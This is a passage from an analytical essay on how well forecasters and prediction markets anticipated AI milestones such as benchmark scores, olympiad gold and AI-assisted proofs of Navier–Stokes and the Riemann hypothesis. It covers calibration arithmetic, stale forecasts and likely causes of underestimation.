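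What counted as "solved by AI" changed while people were trading. In August, Epoch AI listed a different problem as solved by humans because its solvers couldn't separate their own ideas from the AI's. In September, it introduced a "human + AI" label for such cases and suggested counting them as AI solutions when an analysis needs a yes or no. In July, it had also removed the first problem that AI solved because it decided the problem wasn't notable enough.

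Metaculus users got a shorter-term version of the question about right. In Metaculus' *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems*, 118 people forecast how many AI-solved problems the benchmark's website would list on 1 May 2026. They gave about a 63% chance to one or fewer, which was the outcome.

### Which questions forecasters underestimated

Forecasters most clearly underestimated benchmark scores when predicting two or more years ahead, as with MATH and the panel's 2027 forecast for FrontierMath. They did much better one year ahead. In the AI Digest survey, two benchmark forecasts were clearly too low, one was too high and two were nearly exact. The shorter horizon may not be the only reason, because the respondents followed AI closely and had already seen several years of rapid gains. In the older Metaculus tournament, questions that resolved within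 a year were no easier to forecast than those that took about two.

Outcomes that depended on many people changing their behavior were mostly lower than forecast. These included the number of research papers, public concern about technology, and what novices achieved in a laboratory with AI's help. Revenue, which depends on millions of customers, was a large exception. Even a group that expected very fast progress forecast only about half the actual amount.

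Forecasters also underestimated AI's chances of solving famous mathematics problems, but the Kalshi markets suggest that this is partly due to the form of the question. Suppose a collection has 50 open problems, and AI has an independent 2% chance of solving each one this year. The chance that it solves at least one is 64%. A forecaster with those beliefs would give the collection a mid-range probability, but a question about whichever problem AI solved would count as a jump.

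## Did the probabilities skip the middle range?

Most of the forecasts that turned out far too low were made only once, and nobody recorded how the forecasters' opinions changed as the event approached. We can only say that a probability skipped the middle range (20% to 80%) if people were still revising it shortly before the event.

The table gives the last documented forecasts from the main groups in each case. Percentages marked "est." are estimates based on the median date or spread of scores that the forecasters gave.

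| Event | Date | Forecasters | Last forecast | When made | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 scores on MATH and MMLU | By 30 June 2022 | Hypermind | Under 5% for each | September 2021 | One-off |
| 2024 scores on MATH and MMLU | 2024 | XPT superforecasters | 9.3% and 7.2% | October 2022 | One-off |
| Olympiad gold | July 2025 | XPT superforecasters | 2.3% | October 2022 | One-off |
| Olympiad gold | July 2025 | Manifold traders | About 26% | July 2025 | Live |
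| Top team's score on the virology test | By April 2025 | Virology panel | About 2% (est.) | December 2024 to February 2025 | One-off |
| FrontierMath score of 90% or more | By September 2026 | LEAP experts | About 4% by the end of 2027 (est.) | Summer 2025 | One-off |
| Navier–Stokes proof | September 2026 | AI Impacts respondents | Under 5% by the end of 2026 (est.) | December 2024 | One-off |
| Navier–Stokes proof | September 2026 | LEAP experts | 10% by 2027 | August to September 2025 | One-off |
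| Navier–Stokes proof | September 2026 | Metaculus users | 26.5% before 2030 | June 2026 | Live |
| Riemann proof | November 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | At most 10% by the end of 2026 | Autumn 2026 | One-off |
| Riemann proof | November 2026 | Metaculus users | 1–2% by the end of 2026 (est.) | Mid-November 2026 | Live, with stale forecasts |

All eight one-off rows are below 20%, but only one of the three live rows is. The comparison is imperfect because the deadlines differ. But the olympiad has both types of forecast for the same event, and the live one was about eleven times as high.

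### Forecasts that nobody updated

The one-off forecasts in the table have no documented updates from before the results came in. By the summer of 2025, the superforecasters who had given olympiad gold a 2.3% chance could have raised their estimate to 40% or left it at about 2%.

The forecasters put low probabilities on those deadlines, so these forecasts can still be wrong. But they don't show a probability moving from 2% to 100%.

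Stale forecasts cause a different problem. Suppose six of a question's ten forecasters entered 3% a year ago and haven't updated since, while the other four recently moved to 60%. The median is 3%. If two of the six now move to 60%, the median becomes 60%, even though there has been no news. A platform's median can therefore stay still while informed opinion moves gradually, then skip part of the range. Mowshowitz suspected that this had happened to the Riemann median, even though Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight.

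### When a sound forecast can jump

A forecaster can jump from a low probability to certainty without having made a mistake. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening within five years, with the same hazard rate throughout. The yearly chance h must satisfy (1 − h)⁵ = 0.8, which makes it about 4.4%. As long as nothing happens, the probability for the original deadline falls, because less time is left:

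| Years without the event | Probability that it happens before the deadline |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 16.3% |
| 2 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 8.5% |
| 4 | 4.4% |

If the event happens in the fifth year, the forecast jumps from 4.4% or less to 100%. One in five such questions ends with a jump from below 20% to 100%, even though the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

In this example, the forecaster correctly starts at 20%, but among the questions where the event happens, the average forecast just before it is about 11%. The definition of a jump uses this last forecast, so it makes even a perfect forecaster of sudden events look too pessimistic.

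*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) uses a similar example in which the quiet periods push the forecast up. A politician will win an election if he avoids a gaffe before the vote. If he has an even chance of a gaffe in each of the last three weeks, his chance of winning starts at one in eight and rises to a quarter, a half and then certainty as each week passes without one. A gaffe at any point takes it to zero.

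Other questions resolve through many small pieces of evidence. Each piece multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by the ratio of its probability if the event will happen to its probability if it won't. A forecast of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 80% means 4 to 1, so moving from 20% to 80% in a single step takes news that is 16 times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't.

A complete proof that a computer has checked easily meets that standard, but a somewhat better benchmark score usually does not. If each piece of news only doubles the odds, a forecast that starts at 5% rises to 10%, 17%, 30%, 46%, 63%, 77% and then 87%. Four of those values, from 30% to 77%, are in the middle range.

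Benchmark results can also be big news. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay by a mathematician who helped with FrontierMath's hardest tier, recalls a feeling at the launch that AI would stay below 5% for years. Scores reached 10% to 25% within months. Most of that rise came from OpenAI's o3. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives its score as 25% and the previous record as 2%. Someone forecasting whether AI would pass 20% that year could reasonably have moved from a low probability to a high one on the day o3's score was announced.

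How suddenly evidence arrives also depends on who is forecasting, so the same event can justify a gradual rise in probability for insiders and a jump for everyone else. A mathematician who heard about Buckmaster and Alpöge's August breakthrough, and then the rumors, could have moved into the middle range for Navier–Stokes and stayed there for a week or two. The public got the news and the proof together on 8 September.

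### How often a forecast should climb

Calibration limits how often a low forecast can reach a high probability. If a calibrated forecaster starts at probability p, the chance that the forecast ever reaches a higher probability x is at most p/x.

The limit holds because, when a calibrated forecast first reaches x, the event has at least an x chance of happening. The chance that the forecast reaches x and the event happens is therefore at least x times the chance of reaching x. It also can't exceed p, the overall chance of the event, so the chance of reaching x is at most p/x.

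If forecasts are calibrated, at most one in ten of those that start at 2% can be expected to reach 20%, at most one in 25 to reach 50%, and at most one in 50 to reach 100%. These limits cover sudden jumps and gradual climbs together, so an overnight jump from 2% to 100% is no stronger evidence against the original 2% than a three-year climb through the middle range. Skipping the middle range may still matter if forecasters had evidence along the way and ignored it.

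The same limit applies to Kalshi's market on P versus NP. A calibrated price of 5% should reach 50% at most one time in ten, and this market's price went from 5% to 50% within about a week. Either something fairly unusual happened, or one of the two prices was wrong.

The limit applies only to a starting point chosen in advance. Anyone who looks back over a long price history and picks its lowest point will find steep climbs much more often.

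### Adding up the changes

Augenblick and Rabin's test uses every change in a forecast instead of just the start and the end. They square each change and add up the squares. For a sound forecaster who starts at p, the expected total by the time the question resolves is p(1 − p).

The proof is short. A sound forecast already includes everything the forecaster can predict, so on average the next one will equal the current one. Earlier changes can't predict later ones, which means that the expected squares of the separate changes add up to the expected square of the total change. The total change is 1 − p with probability p, if the event happens, and −p with probability 1 − p, if it doesn't. The expected square is therefore

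p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

For a forecast of 5%, the expected total of the squared changes is 0.0475. A jump straight from 5% to 100% adds 0.95², or 0.9025, which is 19 times the expected total. A drop straight from 5% to zero adds only 0.0025. One such jump and 19 such drops add up to 0.95, which is the total a sound forecaster should expect from 20 questions at 5%.

When each forecast changes only once, this test is the same as checking that one event in 20 happens. It becomes more useful when forecasts swing back and forth, because it can detect too much movement even if every question ends as expected. It is much worse at detecting too little movement. Augenblick and Rabin show that a sound forecast can rise from 50% to 100% in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing, so the test cannot reject a single smooth path for moving too little.

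The researchers applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who had answered questions on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, given how much certainty the forecasters gained. Prices on the sports betting exchange Betfair moved by about the right amount, once the researchers removed very short-term changes that were probably noise. If forecasters on AI questions have been too slow to move, their usual error has been the opposite of the geopolitical forecasters' error.

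The two results may be compatible. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports a controlled experiment and market data in which people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. The live forecasts on AI may include an example of each. Manifold traders cut their price for olympiad gold from 44% to about 26% in a few weeks, partly on the weak evidence that no company had announced an attempt. Metaculus users only about doubled their estimate of the yearly chance of a Riemann proof during a period that included the Navier–Stokes proof and hundreds of other new results. The P versus NP market doesn't fit the pattern very well, because its traders moved the price enormously in response to strong evidence.

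Too few live AI forecasts have full price histories for a proper test. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the main version of their test only when the squared changes in probability add up to at least 3. Four jumps would be enough to reach that total, but a sample made up of jumps would fail the test however good the forecasters were.

The test can be used even on questions that haven't resolved, because over any period the expected sum of squared changes should equal the expected fall in p(1 − p). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that nobody can yet check calibration on artificial general intelligence directly, and suggests tracking accuracy on nearer questions. With enough forecasters and enough history, the movement of the long-range forecasts could be another check.

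### The four XPT questions

The Forecasting Research Institute gives each XPT group's probabilities for the outcomes of four AI questions (MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and olympiad gold). The superforecasters' probabilities add up to 0.39 and the subject experts' to 0.99, so the superforecasters should have expected fewer than one of the four outcomes and the experts about one, but all four happened. The resolved questions also covered other indicators of AI progress, so these four may not be a complete set.

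If the four were independent, the chance of all four happening would be the product of their probabilities, which is about 3 in 100,000 for the superforecasters and 2 in 1,000 for the experts. Those figures are much too small, so they make the forecasts look worse than they were.

Multiplying the probabilities treats the four outcomes as independent, but all of them depended on how fast language models improved. A superforecaster could have thought that rapid progress was very unlikely but would produce all four outcomes together. If the outcomes were completely dependent, the chance of all four would equal the lowest of the four probabilities, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The right figures lie somewhere between these and the ones that assume independence, and nobody asked the participants how closely they thought the outcomes were linked.

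The olympiad question is also on the list because AI won gold in 2025. It asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it would still be open if AI had failed that year. Forecasters who call an event unlikely can be marked down as soon as it happens, but they get no credit for a "no" until the deadline passes. For example, the XPT asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

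The three benchmark questions had fixed dates and avoid this problem. These are the chances that all three outcomes would happen:

| Group | If independent | If completely dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.13% | 7.2% |
| Subject experts | 2.3% | 21.4% |

The experts' forecasts could easily have been reasonable, even though AI then progressed quickly for a couple of years. This is harder to believe of the superforecasters' forecasts, but the result isn't conclusive for them either.

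The calculation assumes that the three benchmark probabilities are for reaching the stated score or higher. If they are for a narrow band around the score, the calculation fails and only the olympiad forecast is left as evidence.

### Counting the events that never happened

The six cases in the table were chosen because they were surprising, so testing calibration requires a list of questions chosen before the outcomes were known.

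*The AI Risk Spectrum* shows how easily the selection goes unnoticed. It claims that AI has consistently surprised experts for over a decade, and gives examples. It also says forecasters underestimated progress again in the 2023 round of Steinhardt's contest. That was true of MMLU, but the MATH score that year was slightly below Steinhardt's own median forecast.

Earlier questions about 2025 had covered every Millennium problem that AI solved in 2026, and they ended without a solution. On Metaculus, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, asked about a solution before July 2025. The 73 forecasters had a median of 1% and a mean of 2.8%. Manifold's *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems* asked almost the same thing and resolved no. On Manifold's *Which Millennium Prize problem will be solved in the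 year 2025*, traders at one point gave Navier–Stokes 4%, the Riemann hypothesis 2%, and three other problems 1% each.

These low forecasts were all correct, but that is only weak evidence that the probabilities weren't too low. The probabilities for the Metaculus question and the five problems add up to 0.10, so even if the true probabilities had been two or three times as high, the chance of the same results would still have been roughly 70% to 80%. The questions also overlap, since a Riemann proof in early 2025 would have settled several at once.

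The lists of questions made in advance give mixed results. The superforecasters' forecasts on the four XPT questions were probably too low. In the 2021 Metaculus set, three of the 30 events with forecasts below 25% happened, about as many as expected if those forecasts averaged 10%. There is no comparable list yet for the most recent mathematics results.

### Defining a surprise as a tripling of the odds

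A surprise can also be defined by how fast the forecast moved, regardless of whether the event happened. Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* uses a definition from a Metaculus question on when machines will match human experts. The odds must at least triple within two months, both in the community's forecast and in a second combined forecast that Metaculus produced. A rise from 60% to 81.8% would qualify, as would one from 90% to 96.4%. The market had 15 traders and a price of 76%.

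Tripled odds are less dramatic than they sound. They turn a forecast of p into a new forecast, x, of 3p/(1 + 2p), so the p/x limit allows this to happen up to (1 + 2p)/3 of the time. For a forecast of 2%, this is about one time in three, and the new forecast would be only 5.8%. A question that stays open for years also contains many two-month periods in which the odds could triple, so a calibrated forecast could easily have one such jump before the question closes.

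The definition of a jump works best for questions that are still open. The odds on P versus NP rose 19-fold in about a week, from 1-to-19 to even, so Kalshi's traders were clearly surprised about AI even though the problem remains unsolved, and the definition can't capture that surprise.

But it gives a strange result for the Riemann hypothesis. If we convert the Metaculus medians to yearly chances, the odds rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 from July to mid-November 2026, so they did not triple even over those four months. By this definition, forecasters weren't surprised by AI's progress towards the proof until the proof came out. A group that reacts too little to strong evidence will register few surprises and then a very large one.

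### What the live forecasts did in each case

The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU were not updated after September of that year. Even a regularly updated forecast on MATH would probably have jumped, because Minerva's score of 50.3% came out on the day of the deadline. The evening before, even an excellent forecaster without inside information should have thought a score that high by the next day very unlikely. The XPT's forecasts for 2024 went out of date, while Metaculus users who kept revising theirs were close to the final MATH score.

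The live probabilities for **Olympiad gold** did not skip the middle range, because every documented price on the main markets in the year before the result was already in it.

For **the virology test**, there is no series of probabilities over time to examine. Any live forecast would have depended on when outsiders learned SecureBio's results, which may have come as one large piece of news.

The panel's low **FrontierMath** forecast also has no series of updates, but in this case a regularly updated one should have risen gradually through the middle range. The best score went from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026, with results such as GPT-5.4 Pro's in between. Each new record would have raised the probability of reaching 90% by the end of 2027.

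The result for **Navier–Stokes** depends on the deadline. In January 2025, Metaculus users gave a 39.3% chance that an AI working alone would solve a Millennium problem and get the proof published before 2030. By June 2026 the forecast had fallen to 26.5%, moving away from the outcome while AI got better at mathematics.

A constant hazard rate would produce most of that fall, shrinking 39.3% to about 30% over those 17 months because less time was left. The forecast moved almost as if forecasters had seen nothing to make them more optimistic, though the period included olympiad gold and, on 20 May 2026, an OpenAI model's counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the counterexample the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The Metaculus question had only 14 forecasters at the start and 17 at the end, so a few stale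 forecasts could explain much of the lack of movement.

The picture is less clear for shorter deadlines. In November 2025, 61 Metaculus users predicted that the next Millennium problem would be solved, by anyone, in September 2031, with a 25% chance of a solution before October 2028. Assuming a constant rate, that implies about a 10% chance by the end of 2026. Other users gave AI a 38% chance of being the solver. These figures imply a 4% to 10% chance of an AI solution by the end of 2026, so such a solution would count as a jump.

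But a month later, Manifold's *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, which asked about a single team, was at 22%. Anyone who believed that price should have put the chance of a solution by any AI or any group at 22% or more. In April 2026, Manifold's broader *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* was at 29% for a date before 2027 and 42% for one before 2028. Those prices are only rough, because its 24 traders also put the chance at 68% before 2032 but 66% before 2033, and a later deadline can't lower the chance. Navier–Stokes was therefore close to the 20% cutoff in live forecasts, so it is hard to call it a skip.

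**The Riemann hypothesis** is the clearest example of forecasts skipping the middle range. In the week of the announcement, forecasters' median still implied a 1–2% chance for the rest of 2026, and the next meaningful forecast was close to 100%. Earlier prices were also low. In October 2025, Manifold traders put 86% on no proof by 2028, which left 14% for all kinds of proof combined, although a proof also had to be published in a journal to count. Häggström, who had followed AI's results in mathematics all year, says the announcement still came as a huge surprise to most people.

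Some of the evidence arrived gradually. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had raised the known minimum share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. The Navier–Stokes result followed in September and the quasi-Riemann result in October.

Suppose a forecaster in July gave a proof a 4% chance in any one year, roughly what the Metaculus median implied, and doubled the odds after each of these three events. By November her estimate would have been 25% a year. With 41 days of 2026 left, she would still have given only about a 3% chance of a proof by New Year, so her forecast would have jumped too. But she would have given about a 27% chance of a proof by the end of 2027, while the Metaculus median implied about 9%. Without inside information, forecasters could almost certainly not have avoided a jump on the year-end question, but those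 who took the autumn's results seriously could already have been in the middle range for the 2027 deadline.

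## Why the forecasts were too low

Benjamin Todd is one of the few forecasters who have explained their own misses. He gives two main reasons why his forecasts from early 2025 were too slow. He did not appreciate how scores grow when they start near zero, and he often put his estimates halfway between AI's older pace of progress and a faster one that began in 2024. Neither reason fully explains the six cases, and there are several others to consider.

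### Straight lines on a bounded scale

A benchmark score can't go below 0% or above 100%, so equal gains in ability don't produce equal gains in the score. A common correction is to convert a score p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.

| Rise in score | Percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
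| 87% to 94% | 7 | 0.85 |

A rise from 2% to 4% is therefore almost as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and more than three times as large as one from 10% to 12%. The last row shows progress on the corrected FrontierMath test from June to September 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% in June, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Anyone who extends a straight line from very low scores should expect too little for the next few years. The LEAP panel's FrontierMath forecasts offer a way to check whether this happened. The best score was 1.03% in June 2024 and 19% in April 2025, the latest figure the panelists had. That is a rise of about 1.8 points a month, or 0.31 a month in log-odds. Continuing each trend gives these scores:

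| Date | Straight line | Log-odds line | Median expert | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 34% | 77% | 31% | 40% |
| September 2026 | 50% | 98% | Not asked | 94% |
| End of 2027 | 77% | Over 99% | 55% | Not yet known |

The log-odds line was far better for September 2026 but far too high for the end of 2025. It assumes that a perfect model would score 100%, but so many of the original test's problems contained errors that even a perfect model would have scored lower. The straight line was more accurate until the test was corrected in June 2026. For that month, the straight line gives 44% and the log-odds line gives 95%. Epoch AI measured 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro on the original problems before the correction.

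It also can't explain why the panel's 2027 forecast was too low, because the median expert was 22 points below the line. The experts must have expected progress to slow. Murphy and colleagues quote one who thought the fastest progress was over and scores were approaching the flat end of an S-curve. An S-curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling, so a score of 19% could be past that point only if the ceiling was below 38%.

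Evidence against such a low ceiling appeared within months. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported in October 2025 that no model had solved more than 29% of the problems in a single run, but that at least one model had solved 57% of them on at least one run. Together, existing models had already solved slightly more of the test than the median expert expected any single model to solve by the end of 2027.

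The bounded scale also does not explain the MATH forecasts from 2021. The Hypermind forecasters expected scores to rise each year in fairly even steps of 0.5 to 0.9 in log-odds, which was roughly the right shape of curve. But the first step, from a starting score of 6.9%, was about four times as large as they expected.

### The faster trend since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best models gained about 8 points a year on it before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration, of 40%, starting in October 2024.

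Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures: the index, the time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Two straight lines fitted these best, one for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

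A forecaster who isn't sure whether a new trend will last may reasonably predict a pace between the old one and the new one. FrontierMath scores took about 14 months from the summer of 2025 to reach 94%. If the new pace was two to three times the old one, a forecaster who averaged them would have expected that score after 19 to 21 months, in early 2027. That is about half a year too late, but still well before the end of 2027, for which the median expert forecast 55%. At the old pace, reaching 94% would have taken 28 to 42 months. The error from averaging is therefore too small to explain the panel's forecast, and many panelists must have expected something close to the old pace or slower.

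The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon matched METR's original trend rather than a newer, faster one. *METR time horizons now 10x year* compares the two: the horizon doubles every seven months in the original trend and every three and a half in the newer one. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which works out at one doubling every seven months. The newer trend was already about two years old, and using it would have given a forecast of about seven hours.

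There were reasonable arguments for expecting a slowdown. Reasoning models depend heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model during training for correct answers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that AI companies said in early 2025 that they could keep increasing the computing power used for reinforcement learning at the same rate for only one or two more years.

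It is also unclear why the trend changed, which makes it hard to say how long the faster trend will last. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* includes the objection that reasoning models may not be the cause, because the faster trend began around February or March 2024 and OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September. Several models without built-in reasoning are also on the faster trend.

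Some forecasters did change their minds. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that new data led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of how long the horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. Largely as a result, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

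The faster trend helps explain the misses on FrontierMath and the two famous mathematics problems. It also partly explains the olympiad result, although the superforecasters who put the chance of gold at 2.3% in 2022 could not have averaged in a trend that hadn't started yet. It does not help explain the 2022 MATH score.

### Base rates from human mathematicians

Forecasters often start from how frequently similar events have happened. For the Millennium problems, Dan Mayland started from the human record before adjusting for AI. But that record reflects how many people work on these problems and how fast they think, and OpenAI could put far more effort into a single week. If 10,000 agents had worked on Navier–Stokes for the full 88 hours, that would be 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work. Most of the agents probably joined late, and an agent's hour isn't equivalent to a mathematician's,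 but the human record contains no effort this concentrated.

The choice of record also mattered for FrontierMath. One panelist started from earlier benchmarks instead of from mathematicians. MATH scores had risen from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024, so the panelist thought a FrontierMath score of 70% to 80% or more was plausible by 2028. Another replied, in effect, that the comparison was wrong because people had designed older benchmarks to be just within AI's reach, whereas FrontierMath was meant to test the limits of human ability. The first panelist's forecast was much closer, although the second's distinction was sensible.

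Human base rates explain less of the Riemann miss than they seem to, because forecasters had already gone well above them. The hypothesis had been open for 167 years. A standard rule for events that have not happened in n years, 1/(n + 2), gives a 0.6% chance of a proof in the next year. The Metaculus median in July 2026 implied 3% to 5%, at least five times the human rate, presumably because of AI.

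They also had no obvious alternative, because until September 2026 AI's own record on the Millennium problems was a list of failures.

### Progress that outsiders could not see

Company secrecy affected four cases. Traders in the Olympiad market lowered their price because they hadn't heard of any serious attempt, while OpenAI and Google were preparing theirs. The virology panel didn't have SecureBio's unpublished results. OpenAI found the Navier–Stokes proof with an unreleased model, and an unreleased Anthropic model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

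Many people dismissed company leaders' hints as hype. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted AI's progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the prediction "pure fantasy". Häggström adds that in September 2024 Marcus had accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis.

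Todd thinks AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading a leader's "in six months" as six to 18 months. Demis Hassabis's hint about a Millennium problem fits this well, as it came true about two months late. However, Todd worked out the rule after the events, and companies may be less accurate in future.

Skepticism had also been the right response to some announcements. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath. Elliot Glazer, the benchmark's lead mathematician, then expected the model to win an olympiad gold medal easily, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The essay, written a few months later by an employee of the European AI Office, concluded that Glazer and the writer had both reacted too strongly. Independent tests of public models later supported that conclusion.

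Kokotajlo and colleagues give such claims a little weight. Some company researchers they respect expect automated AI research sooner than they do, but many others expect it later. They reason that if nobody inside the companies thought it possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so some insiders' belief that it is possible must count slightly in its favor.

The main objection to secrecy as an explanation is that it covers too short a time. OpenAI had the Navier–Stokes proof about a week after it began training the model, and its own staff had not expected it. An outsider with full access to OpenAI in July would have learned little about that model, and secrecy can't account for a median forecast of 2054. Secrecy does explain why forecasts were still low in the last weeks or months, and it may be most of the explanation for the virology test.

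### Old entries and small crowds

Stale forecasts help explain why Metaculus medians moved so little during 2026. A forecast with a fixed deadline should fall as time runs out, so one that its author has forgotten can be too high. In these cases, stale forecasts were too low because the good news about AI and mathematics should have raised them by more than the lost time lowered them.

Small crowds forecast too high as well as too low. When Metaculus had 15 forecasters on the best FrontierMath score for 2025, their median was 65.7% and their middle 50% range was 52% to 78.5%. The result was about 40%, below that entire range, although the median later came down close to the result.

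New forecasts by large, paid groups, which contained no outdated entries, were also low. LEAP's superforecasters answered after the Navier–Stokes proof and still gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

### Rules that delayed the official answer

Some low forecasts were partly correct, because the official answer was bound to come later than the achievement. This matters most for Navier–Stokes. Suppose every LEAP expert had read the question as Mayland did and allowed two years between a published proof and the Clay Institute's decision. The median forecasts of 10% by the end of 2027 and 20% by the end of 2030 would then mean a 10% chance of a proof by the end of 2025 and a 20% chance by the end of 2028. If that chance rose at a constant rate between those dates, it would be about 12% by early September 2026.

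Without the two-year delay, the same forecasts imply a probability of about 5%. So the most generous reading more than doubles the panel's probability but leaves it below 20%. That reading is almost certainly too generous, since it implies that the median expert gave a 10% chance of a proof within about four months of the survey.

Rules about publication also lowered some of the market prices on the Riemann hypothesis. They don't explain the low forecasts for MATH or the virology test, which were resolved by score alone. The AI Impacts survey had no official resolution, and its respondents gave the latest date of any group.

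### One mistake repeated across many questions

If AI progresses faster than a forecaster expects, many of their forecasts will be too low at once. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that models' scores on different benchmarks are well correlated, even across subjects. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the tests in the AI Digest survey partly measure the same underlying ability.

The average LEAP expert also put a 23% chance on "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI matching or surpassing the best people in most fields, and 28% on "slow" progress, with AI staying close to its 2025 level. Views on the overall pace link the forecasts for separate achievements, as with the four XPT questions.

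The first surprise should raise the other forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a 25% chance. Each of several milestones has a 60% chance if progress is fast and a 2% chance if it isn't, so she gives each one 16.5%. If one of them happens, her probability of fast progress should rise to 91%, and her probability for each of the others to 55%. The other milestones become more likely only because fast progress does, since she has no new evidence specific to them.

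Real milestones aren't linked this tightly. Scores on written virology questions rose sharply while novices in a laboratory got no measurable help from AI, and one survey's forecasts were too low for AI companies' revenue but too high for public concern. The yearly chance that Metaculus forecasters gave a Riemann proof only about doubled between July and mid-November 2026, which suggests that they treated the other results as much weaker evidence than this forecaster would. Correlated errors explain why so many misses came together, but not why the forecasters underestimated the pace.

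### Were the problems easier than people thought?

After the Riemann proof, some people argued that if AI had solved the problem sooner than expected, perhaps the problem was easier than expected. Häggström calls this kind of argument "mostly cope". He quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. Soares accepted the point but replied that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding "radically more efficient AI algos" might be too.

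A single success can't settle whether a problem was easy or the solver was strong. Epoch AI uses a model of test results that makes this precise. The log-odds that an AI solves a problem are

a(θ − b)

where θ is the AI's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, and a is how sharply the problem separates strong solvers from weak ones. Only the difference between θ and b affects the result. A success that seemed unlikely may mean that θ is higher than people thought or that b is lower.

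Researchers can use results from many problems and several AI models to distinguish improvement in AI from problems that were easier than mathematicians thought. A problem's difficulty stays the same when a new model attempts it, so if older models fail and a new one succeeds, the new one is probably better. If AI had not improved, the October 2026 results would mean that mathematicians had overestimated the difficulty of hundreds of problems at once, which would be odd.

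There is good evidence that the Navier–Stokes problem was easier than people had thought. The official problem allows an outside force, an option most experts had ignored, and mathematicians had recently been making progress. OpenAI's model also tried all six open Millennium problems in September and solved only this one, and the first to be solved is more likely than the others to be one whose difficulty people had overestimated. The 2025 olympiad also suited AI, since five of its problems were fairly approachable.

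The case that the problem was easier than its reputation is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's September model had already failed to solve it, and the eventual proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Even if it was easier, that wouldn't excuse the low forecasts, since judging the problem's difficulty was part of the forecasters' job.

Soares's comparison with AI research is reasonable as a warning, but it goes beyond the evidence. Mathematics is well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check a proof. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. AI research includes a lot of programming, but also expensive experiments that take time to produce results.

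### Which causes explain the most cases

The causes overlap, so their ranking is a judgment. When two causes apply to the same number of cases, the one that accounts for more of the error comes first.

| Cause | Cases it helps to explain | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Faster trend since 2024 | Olympiad, FrontierMath, Navier–Stokes, Riemann | Averaging the two trends costs months, not years |
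| Progress outsiders could not see | Olympiad, virology test, Navier–Stokes, Riemann | Covers only the last weeks or months |
| Human base rates | Navier–Stokes, Riemann | Riemann forecasts were already well above them |
| Stale forecasts | Navier–Stokes, Riemann | New forecasts were low too |
| Slow resolution rules | Navier–Stokes, some Riemann markets | Even a generous reading gives only 12% |
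| Straight-line extrapolation | None of the six, though Todd blames it for some of his own misses | The FrontierMath panel was below the line |

None of these causes explains well why forecasts of the 2022 MATH score were too low. A commenter gave Steinhardt a better explanation, which is that the forecasters' ranges were too narrow.

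## Which ways of asking would have caught the jumps

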